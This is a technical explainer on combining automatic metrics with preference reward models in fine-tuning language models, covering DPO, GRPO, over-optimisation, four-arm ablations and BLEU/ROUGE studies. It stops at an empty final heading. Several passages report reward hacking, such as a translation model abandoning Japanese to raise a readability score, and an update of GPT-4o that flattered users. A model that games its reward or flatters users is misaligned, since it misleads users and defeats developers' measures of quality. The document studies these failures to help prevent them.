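# Combining Automatic Metrics and Human-Feedback Rewards in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

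## The two kinds of reward and how an ablation separates them

Fine-tuning takes a generative model that has already learned from a large body of text, audio or images and adjusts it towards the outputs its developers want. Developers can give the model good examples to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

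Some rewards come from an automatic metric, a score computed without human input during training. Examples are the word overlap between a summary and a reference summary, an estimate of audio quality, or the result from a program that checks arithmetic answers. Other rewards come from a preference reward model, a separate network that learns from pairs of outputs in which a judge has marked the better one, and then scores new outputs. The judges were originally people, hence the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but now they are often other AI models.

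Developers of large language models commonly use both kinds of reward. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, divides the work after pretraining into imitation of examples, preference fine-tuning (largely for style and tastes that are hard to quantify) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Common use doesn't show that each reward contributes. Two rewards are complementary if training on both beats training on either alone, with equal effort and on a measure that neither reward defines. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or isolates one component to measure what it contributes.

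### Fine-tuning against a reward

In each round of training, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples one or more outputs for each. The reward function scores every output. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected or than other outputs for the same prompt. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

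With nothing to restrain it, this loop drives the policy towards whatever scores highest, sensible or not. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

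where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single output the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier that output has become. At $\beta = 0.1$, an output that is now twenty times as likely as before costs $0.1 \times \ln 20$, about 0.3 of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

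### Scores from choices

A judge who picks the better of two outputs supplies no number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each output has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

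Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the judge did prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the judge chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would not change the loss. A preference score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, which causes problems when it is added to another quantity.

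Rafailov and colleagues also showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Turned round, that equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the pairs:

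$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected output. This is direct preference optimisation, DPO. It needs no sampling during training, only a fixed set of pairs, and the method is indifferent to where the pairs came from. A person may have ordered them, or a chatbot, or a metric.

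### Scores relative to a group

Algorithms that sample during training need a baseline for "better than expected". PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard one, trains an extra network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper scheme called group relative policy optimisation, GRPO. The policy samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 per question in DeepSeek's own run, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, over the group standard deviation:

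$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers to a sum is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. A single pass in eight answers gets +2.65, while each of seven passes in eight gets +0.38. When all answers pass or all fail, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage in such a group is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

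### Over-optimisation

Any reward is a proxy for quality, and with enough optimisation the reward keeps rising after quality stops improving. Training past that point is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score as $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight above). With more preference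 data the decline started later, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Noise is part of the mechanism. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise with the same variance. Picking outputs for high proxy scores then selects for noise as much as for quality, and each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. But Gao and colleagues point out that such noise would only slow the gains, not reverse them, so something else must cause the fall, such as features that the proxy rewards and the gold model doesn't. In their experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the quality available at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

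*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since derived how far optimisation should go. In its analysis, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Past $K \approx \log M$, further optimisation brings no more gain because the comparisons provide no more information. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%, ignoring constants. The paper's experiments fit the formula closely, again with a large model (70 billion parameters) in place of human judges. DPO does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's curve to DPO-type training, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and found that it described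 the results well.

This matters for combining rewards because a second signal can help simply by limiting how much the policy optimizes the first. If adding a metric to a preference reward only keeps the policy closer to its starting point, stopping training earlier would have had the same effect without the metric.

### Four sorts of automatic metric

The oldest metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, compare an output with a human-written reference and reward matching words and phrases. They take little compute but give no credit for paraphrase. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, writes that early attempts to train on them produced disfluent text full of the right words. Embedding metrics turn both texts into vectors and measure how close the vectors are, so they give credit for the same meaning in different words. Gehrmann reports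 that moving from lexical to semantic similarity considerably reduced this kind of reward hacking.

A verifier returns only pass or fail. It compares a final answer with the known one, runs a program against tests, or checks that a reply has the requested format. Few other rewards are as reliable, but a verifier covers only what somebody could write a check for. For example, one that compares only final answers will pass a right answer reached by wrong steps.

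Some automatic metrics are models trained on human ratings. BLEURT and CometKiwi predict how people would rate a translation, and the Perspective API, trained on millions of human annotations, predicts whether readers would find a text toxic. These count as automatic because no person is involved during fine-tuning. Like a preference reward model, though, each is a network that learned from human judgements to score an output.

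The distinction between automatic metrics and reward models is thin. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark where the task is to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. On the hard English-to-Chinese pairs it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77%. The metric was therefore not better in general, but it was good enough to include in the comparison, which nobody had done before. He also found that fewer than a tenth of the citations in either field go to the other. Two differences remain. Metric builders usually ask raters about one defined quality, such as accuracy, while preference data record an overall choice. A metric also normally comes ready-made, whereas developers often train a preference reward model on outputs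 from the policy they are about to improve.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used both kinds of reward. To make GPT-2 less toxic, they used Perspective as the reward. For long answers to questions, they paid workers to mark irrelevant, false and missing content, and trained a reward model on each kind of mark. These marks are human feedback but not preferences. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* looks like the preference kind because it is a network that grades each answer, but its training labels came from a rule that checked answers for correctness, not from human preferences. The term "reward model" therefore doesn't identify the source of the judgments, so one has to check the training labels each time.

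### Ways of joining the signals

The most obvious method is a weighted sum. Wu and colleagues multiplied the output of each of their three reward models by a weight, added the results, subtracted the KL penalty and trained with PPO. The character of the answers depended on the weights.

A sum works only if the scales match. Suppose a verifier gives 0 or 1 and a preference reward model gives scores between −5 and 5, and a developer simply adds them. Here is a group of four answers:

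| Answer | Check | Preference score | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each signal is scaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.29 | +0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.59 | +1.29 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1.18 | +0.47 |
| D | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.47 | −2.18 |

Training most increases the probability of C, which is wrong, and reduces the probability of A, which is right. Wrong answers can often outrank right ones in other cases too. If preference scores are uniformly distributed over their range and independent of correctness, a right answer outranks a wrong one only 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

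*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. A check that half the answers pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a preference score spread evenly from −5 to 5 has one of 2.89. The check therefore has a correlation of 0.17 with the advantage, and the preference score has one of 0.99. The relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt, so a reward model with a wide nominal range but similar scores within each group would reduce the check's influence less.

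MO-GRPO addresses this by standardising each reward within the group before adding them, which brings both correlations to 0.71. One test rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for both accuracy, measured by BLEURT, and readability. Under plain GRPO, a Llama model stopped writing Japanese and answered in simple English, which raised its readability score. GPT-4o-mini, a judge not used in training, preferred this model's output to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, against 68.8% for MO-GRPO. On the Chinese task, with a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language, plain GRPO reached 71.5% and MO-GRPO 74.0%, so most of plain GRPO's shortfall came from answering in the wrong language.

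Standardising gives the check equal weight, but the last column of the table shows that C, a wrong answer with an appealing style, still scores higher than A. A developer who wants correctness to come first needs a gate or a priority order. A gate multiplies the preference score by the check or discards any answer that fails. A priority order ranks every passing answer above every failing one and uses the preference score only to sort within each group. HERO, in which a reward model grades answers within the groups set by a checker's verdict, belongs to this family. *G3PO* (2026) attributes its gains to giving the verifier strict priority, not merely to having two signals.

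Developers can also apply the signals one after the other. Tülu 3, an open recipe described in the RLHF Book, trains first on about a million preference pairs and then on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable answers. This avoids having to reconcile the scales of the two rewards, but the later stage can undo some of the earlier training, and developers also have to justify the order.

A metric can also be used to build the training pairs. It scores several outputs for a prompt, the highest-scoring one is labelled "preferred" and a lower-scoring one "rejected", and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The data then have the form of human preferences but contain none, unless people helped choose or fit the metric. Lastly, different prompts can use different signals, with a verifier for mathematics and a preference reward model for advice or small talk. In this setup the two never score the same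 output, so one can add to the other only through what the policy transfers between tasks.

### Three reasons to expect a gain

People who combine the signals usually have one of three arguments in mind. Each is a hypothesis, and each can fail.

The signals may *cover different qualities*. A check can establish that an answer is correct, and a person can judge whether it is clear or kind. If so, training on one signal should improve the quality it covers and neglect the other, while training on both should maintain both. Qualities can conflict, however, and Wu and colleagues found that their three reward models competed with one another. Ichihara and colleagues set up a more direct conflict by pairing a preference reward model known to favor long answers with a metric that rewarded staying close to a reference length. Plain GRPO on a Qwen model raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81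 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With both rewards given equal influence, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome for opposed goals, and it may be, but the model scored almost the same before training.

It may also be that the signals *make different errors*, so that each corrects the other. This one can be put into numbers. Take pairs of outputs in which one is truly better, and let each signal's verdict be a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 and mean $\mu$, positive when it favours the better output. The signal is then right with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A signal that is right 60% of the time has $\mu_1 = 0.253$, and one that is right 70% of the time has $\mu_2 = 0.524$. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by its $\mu$, which gives

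$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2} = 0.582, \qquad \Phi(0.582) \approx 0.72$$

So the pair together is right 72% of the time, two points better than the stronger signal alone. With correlation $\rho$ between the errors, the formula becomes

$$\mu^2 = \frac{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2-2\rho\mu_1\mu_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

With optimal weights, the accuracy is 70.3% at $\rho = 0.3$, and the gain disappears at 0.48. Beyond that, the optimal weight on the weaker signal is negative, and few developers would subtract a reward. The weights matter as much as the correlation. An equal-weight sum is right 70.9% of the time with independent errors, but only 68.5% at $\rho = 0.3$, where leaving out the weaker signal would be more accurate.

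If both signals are derived from human ratings, we should expect their errors to be positively correlated. Gehrmann lists the faults that researchers have found in learned judges, including biases toward length, confident tone, and style over content, and a metric fitted to similar raters may well share them. A verifier's errors are more likely to be independent.

It is also uncertain how well a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models against reward models of varying accuracy and got the best results from moderately accurate ones. This is weak evidence, because they used one dataset and evaluated the policies with reward models that were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones they trained against.

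The remaining argument is that *the verifier's signal is reliable but sparse, while the preference reward model's is graded but noisy*. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time. In a group of eight answers, the chance that all of them fail is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so about two groups in three provide no learning signal if the verifier is the only reward. A preference reward model would still rank those eight answers, but the ranking may be noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on questions with several equally acceptable answers and found that they gave different scores to answers of equal worth. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 yield advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, exactly as scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would. Drawing more samples also reduces sparsity.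 With 64 answers per group, the share of all-fail groups drops to 4%. A fair test of this argument would therefore give the verifier-only arm the computing time that the reward model would have used.

### The four-arm ablation

The ablation that separates the two signals has four arms: neither signal, the metric only, the preference reward only, and both. MusicRL, a text-to-music system from 2024, is one of the few cases with all four. The signals are complementary if the arm with both beats the better of the single-signal arms. Suppose an independent panel gives the four arms 50, 60, 64 and 66 points, respectively. The signals are complementary, since 66 beats 64, but they overlap heavily, since their separate gains of 10 and 14 combine to only 16. Without the preference-only arm, the preference reward would still appear to add six points to the metric, but readers would not learn that the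 metric adds only two to the preference reward.

*CriticHack* (2026), a paper on robot control, shows how leaving out one arm of an ablation can mislead. Its combined reward multiplies a learned visual score by the output of a trained success detector. In a drawer task, this product reward reached 56 and 52 successes out of 64 in two training runs, but the success detector alone reached 55 and 53, so the results don't show a benefit from combining the two. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) did find a benefit from combining rewards. It rewarded a model for getting the parts of an answer right, for putting them together correctly, or for both, and rewarding both worked better than rewarding either alone. However, both rewards were automatic, and the evaluation metric, an exact match with the correct answer, is nearly the sum of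 the two.

The four arms also need controls because, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure. Every arm should train for the same number of steps. When the signals are applied in sequence, the "both" arm trains twice as long unless the single-signal arms are extended to match. Since over-optimisation can make a longer run worse, the arms should be compared at equal length and again at each arm's best checkpoint, chosen on separate data.

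Every arm needs its learning rate and KL penalty tuned, and the combined arm also needs its reward weights tuned, as the Gaussian example showed. If developers try ten settings for the combined arm and one for each single-signal arm, the combined arm wins partly because it was tuned more.

Repeating a run with *several seeds*, or different random starting conditions, shows how much results vary by chance. In a stacking task in *CriticHack*, two runs of the same success-detector arm under GRPO ended at 50 and 55 successes out of 64, a wider gap than most of the effects in question. The number of judgements also matters. With 500 side-by-side comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 points, so a true win rate of 52% would be hard to tell from 50%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 comparisons.

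The arms should be compared on a measure that none of them trained on. Wu and colleagues reported that their denser version of the toxicity reward cut the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, but the same detector had supplied the reward and measured the result. Their fluency measure, which no arm had trained on, is better evidence that the text had not degenerated. A different AI judge is an improvement, and blind comparison by people is better still, though even people can miss the same flaws that the reward misses. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly, and withdrew it three days later. According to the company's account, which Lambert goes through in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, one added signal had overpowered the main rewards, the offline benchmarks looked good, and users who tried the new version in a live comparison preferred it. Some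 expert testers had remarked that the model "felt off", but, as Lambert notes, no test before release measured flattery.

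## Summaries and instructions: word-overlap scores against learned reward models

Word-overlap scores are among the rewards for text that take the least computation, and two teams have compared them directly with preference reward models, with different results. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used each signal to pick summaries, and people clearly preferred the summaries chosen with the reward model. In 2025, a team from the University of Maryland and elsewhere trained models to follow instructions, and word overlap worked about as well as a reward model. Of the several differences between the studies, the most important was probably the quality of the reference texts.

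### How BLEU and ROUGE count words

Both scores count the n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, that an output shares with a reference, which may come from a person or another model. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With equal weights for runs of one to four words, the formula is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

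where $p_n$ is the precision for runs of $n$ words, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a model from scoring well with a few safe words.

ROUGE puts more emphasis on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output reproduces. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, defines ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall for single words and word pairs, respectively. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

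Suppose the reference is "The bank raised its interest rate in March", and a model writes one false sentence and one true one:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cut its interest rate in March (false) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| The bank put up borrowing costs in March (true) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0 |

The false sentence shares seven of its eight words with the reference, along with five of its seven word pairs, three of its six three-word runs and two of its five four-word runs. Its BLEU is $(7/8 \times 5/7 \times 3/6 \times 2/5)^{1/4} = 0.59$. The true sentence shares no three-word run with the reference, so its BLEU is zero unless the software adds a small amount to counts of zero. A second reference containing "put up borrowing costs" would raise its score, because a match with any reference counts.

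### Early training on overlap scores

Translation models originally learned by predicting the next word of a correct translation. In use, they have to continue their own text, including its mistakes, which they don't encounter in this training. Developers also wanted to raise BLEU directly, but BLEU has no gradient because it counts matching words. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score. According to *TensorBLEU* (2025), a paper on computing the metric faster, Ranzato and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2015, using the REINFORCE algorithm. Researchers soon applied the same method to summaries, using ROUGE as the score.

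A rise in BLEU during reinforcement learning does not always come from the information in the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward and raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 for every output, the score reached 30.72. They explain that REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever the model samples, in proportion to the reward. The model mostly samples words that already have high probability, so a constant positive reward tends to make those words even more likely. This makes the distribution more sharply peaked, which can raise BLEU on its own.

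*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later disputed part of this. Its experiments separated gains in BLEU from the sharpening effect and confirmed that the choice of reward matters. The constant-reward run was still a good control, and few papers include one. In GRPO, equal rewards produce no learning, so the equivalent control is a random reward.

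A rise in the trained metric is also weak evidence because it can come at the expense of other metrics. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports separate runs on spoken question answering with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR (another overlap metric) as the reward. Each run did best on its own metric, usually at the expense of the others. BLEU gave the best average, but the comparison used only overlap metrics.

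### Reddit summaries and human comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 posts from the forum site Reddit, about two thirds of them on relationships, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the post's own author. Paid human labelers read pairs of summaries and chose the better one, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. To keep quality high, the researchers had labelers write down what they understood from each summary alone before seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities. On a shared subset, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

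The team trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained GPT-3-style policies against it with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of comparisons. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it was about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

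Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the reward model using best-of-$N$, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate the post writers' own summaries generated $N$ summaries of a post, and the team kept the one that scored highest on the metric. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 6.6 at the largest setting, $N = 2048$. The team did this with ROUGE and with three reward models, and labelers compared the selected summaries with the post writers' own.

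With best-of-$N$ selection by ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked at a smaller $N$ and a substantially lower level than with selection by any of the reward models, and it fell much faster after the peak. Best-of-$N$ does not change the model's parameters, so an unstable training algorithm cannot explain this result.

Optimising too strongly against a reward model also made summaries worse. The team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores ran opposite to human preference. Gao and colleagues later measured the same over-optimisation curve using a simulated judge, but people judged these summaries, so the decline can't be an artefact of simulation.

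The paper also measured how often each signal agreed with labelers about which of two summaries from the same model was better. On summaries from the larger imitation-trained model, ROUGE agreed 57% of the time, no better than a rule that always picked the longer summary. The larger reward model agreed 70% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another. On summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE fell to chance (50%) and the reward model fell to 62%. A metric that is only slightly better than chance can thus lose that advantage as the policy improves.

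Some of the reward model's advantage came from detecting errors like the one in the bank example. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, although nearly all the words were the same. It also had faults, including a bias towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues did not combine ROUGE with the reward model, so their experiment shows which signal was better but not whether the two were complementary.

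### BLEU against strong models' answers

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to word-overlap scores, but with better references. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote. For each prompt, they collected new answers from strong models as references. They then used BLEU to pick whichever of the two original answers overlapped more with these references.

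| Signal | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both) |

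Agreement rose as the researchers added references, up to five. The order slightly confounds this result, because Gemini and DeepSeek came first and Claude, a better reference, came fourth. Agreement was about two points higher with five references than with a single Claude reference, and with 889 votes each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU did best on writing and code and badly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

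The training experiments used GRPO on three models. The prompts were the 5,000 on which the untrained models' answers had the lowest BLEU, out of a pool of 50,000 from the Tülu 3 collection. The references were the answers already in that collection, 45% of them written by people and the rest by models such as ChatGPT. One arm received BLEU as the reward, another the score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a third a random number between 0 and 1. Other arms simply imitated the references. The figures are averages over four benchmarks of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

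| Model | Before | Random reward | BLEU | Reward model | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | not run | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

The random-reward arm tested whether the gain came from BLEU or would have appeared with any reward. Other researchers had recently found that random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics, apparently by bringing out habits the models already had, and the same might have happened with general instructions. But a random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, so BLEU evidently provided a useful training signal.

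The BLEU reward looks less impressive next to the imitation results. One pass over the data takes far fewer training steps for imitation than for GRPO, which generates eight answers per prompt. When both methods were trained for the same number of steps, imitating the same references beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues rightly note that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from the references and rather little from the reinforcement learning.

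BLEU also depended on which prompts the model trained on. When the larger Qwen model trained on 1,000 prompts, it averaged 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with a random selection and 33.4 with the easiest, slightly below the untrained model.

In a small human evaluation, two co-authors who had not set up the task compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so they aren't win rates. The second annotator preferred the reward-model arm's answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs. The two annotators agreed only modestly. The BLEU-trained model's answers scored higher than the reward-model arm's on an automatic measure of factual accuracy for two sets of questions, and about the same for a third. Neither arm had trained on this measure.

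### Both signals together

In the first of two tests of the combination, Chang and colleagues put BLEU scores (with one Claude reference) and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average agreed with Chatbot Arena users more often than either score did alone, so the two must have made partly different errors.

They then trained the larger Qwen model on the combined reward, using the 1,000 hardest prompts. Their other runs on those prompts supply the remaining three arms of the ablation. The untrained model averaged 34.3, compared with 45.3 after training on BLEU alone, 44.1 on the reward model alone, and 43.9 on both. By this test the signals are not complementary, but the differences among the trained models are small. BLEU beat the reward model here but trailed it in the 5,000-prompt run, so a difference of about a point means little. The researchers also did little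 tuning, and the combined reward had the most to tune.

The gain in agreement may have failed to carry over because Chatbot Arena pairs usually come from different chatbots and can differ a great deal, while GRPO compares eight answers from a single policy, which are much more alike. ROUGE's accuracy fell from 57% to chance on summaries from an improved policy, which shows how much a metric's accuracy depends on the texts being compared. Also, putting the two scores on a common scale across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that they have equal influence within each group of eight.

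### Why overlap lost once and held up once

An overlap score is highest when the output copies the reference, so a model that maximises it perfectly can only match the reference's quality. In the Reddit experiment, labelers compared each summary with the one the post's author had written, so a model that maximised ROUGE perfectly would have tied at 50%. The reward model did not have this limit, and labelers preferred the summaries from policies trained on it more than 60% of the time. In the instruction experiment, the references were much better than anything the untrained models could write, so imitating them improved the outputs, and no arm came close to matching them.

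The models also started from different points. The model that summarized Reddit posts had already been trained to imitate the posters' own summaries, so ROUGE favored outputs that resembled its training texts. The Qwen models had not been trained on their references before. Llama had, because GRPO didn't work on it until it had been trained to imitate the references in the whole pool. BLEU then added only 3 points for Llama, compared with 10 for the larger Qwen model. But the reward model added just as little for Llama, so the cause may be Llama itself.

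Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, provide a better test of this. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 instructions and first trained two models to imitate the answers. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction, some signal picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on the pair. Only the signal changed between arms. The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's:

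| Signal that picked the pairs | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |
| The model itself as judge, without the reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| The model itself as judge, with the reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

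After imitation, ROUGE still helped, by about ten points on Arena-Hard but only two or so on AlpacaEval. It trailed the reward model everywhere, so a strong reference is not enough for word overlap to match a reward model. The last row used the same references as the ROUGE row and did far better, so much of the loss came from counting matching words rather than from the references themselves. Shi and colleagues didn't select hard prompts, which had mattered so much for BLEU, and they used ROUGE and DPO where the Maryland team used BLEU and GRPO. Any of these differences could account for part of the discrepancy.

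An outside evaluation also found the BLEU-trained models weaker than their own paper suggests. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested the released versions on three chat benchmarks and one creative-writing benchmark. The Qwen model averaged 19.7 and the Llama model 11.6. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained models from the same two families with a reward model, without letting them reason before answering, and these averaged 30.3 and 19.3. The prompts and training recipes differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Results can also depend heavily on the evaluation. On WildBench, one of the shared benchmarks, the Maryland team's score for its BLEU-trained Qwen model converts to about +31 on a scale from −100 to 100, while Bhaskar and colleagues measured −6.5.

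The Reddit experiment also optimised its metric much harder, raising $N$ until quality fell, whereas the BLEU runs stopped after one pass through 5,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues did not plot quality against the amount of optimisation, so nobody knows where quality peaks when optimising for BLEU, even with good references.

### Reference quality and the preferences inside it

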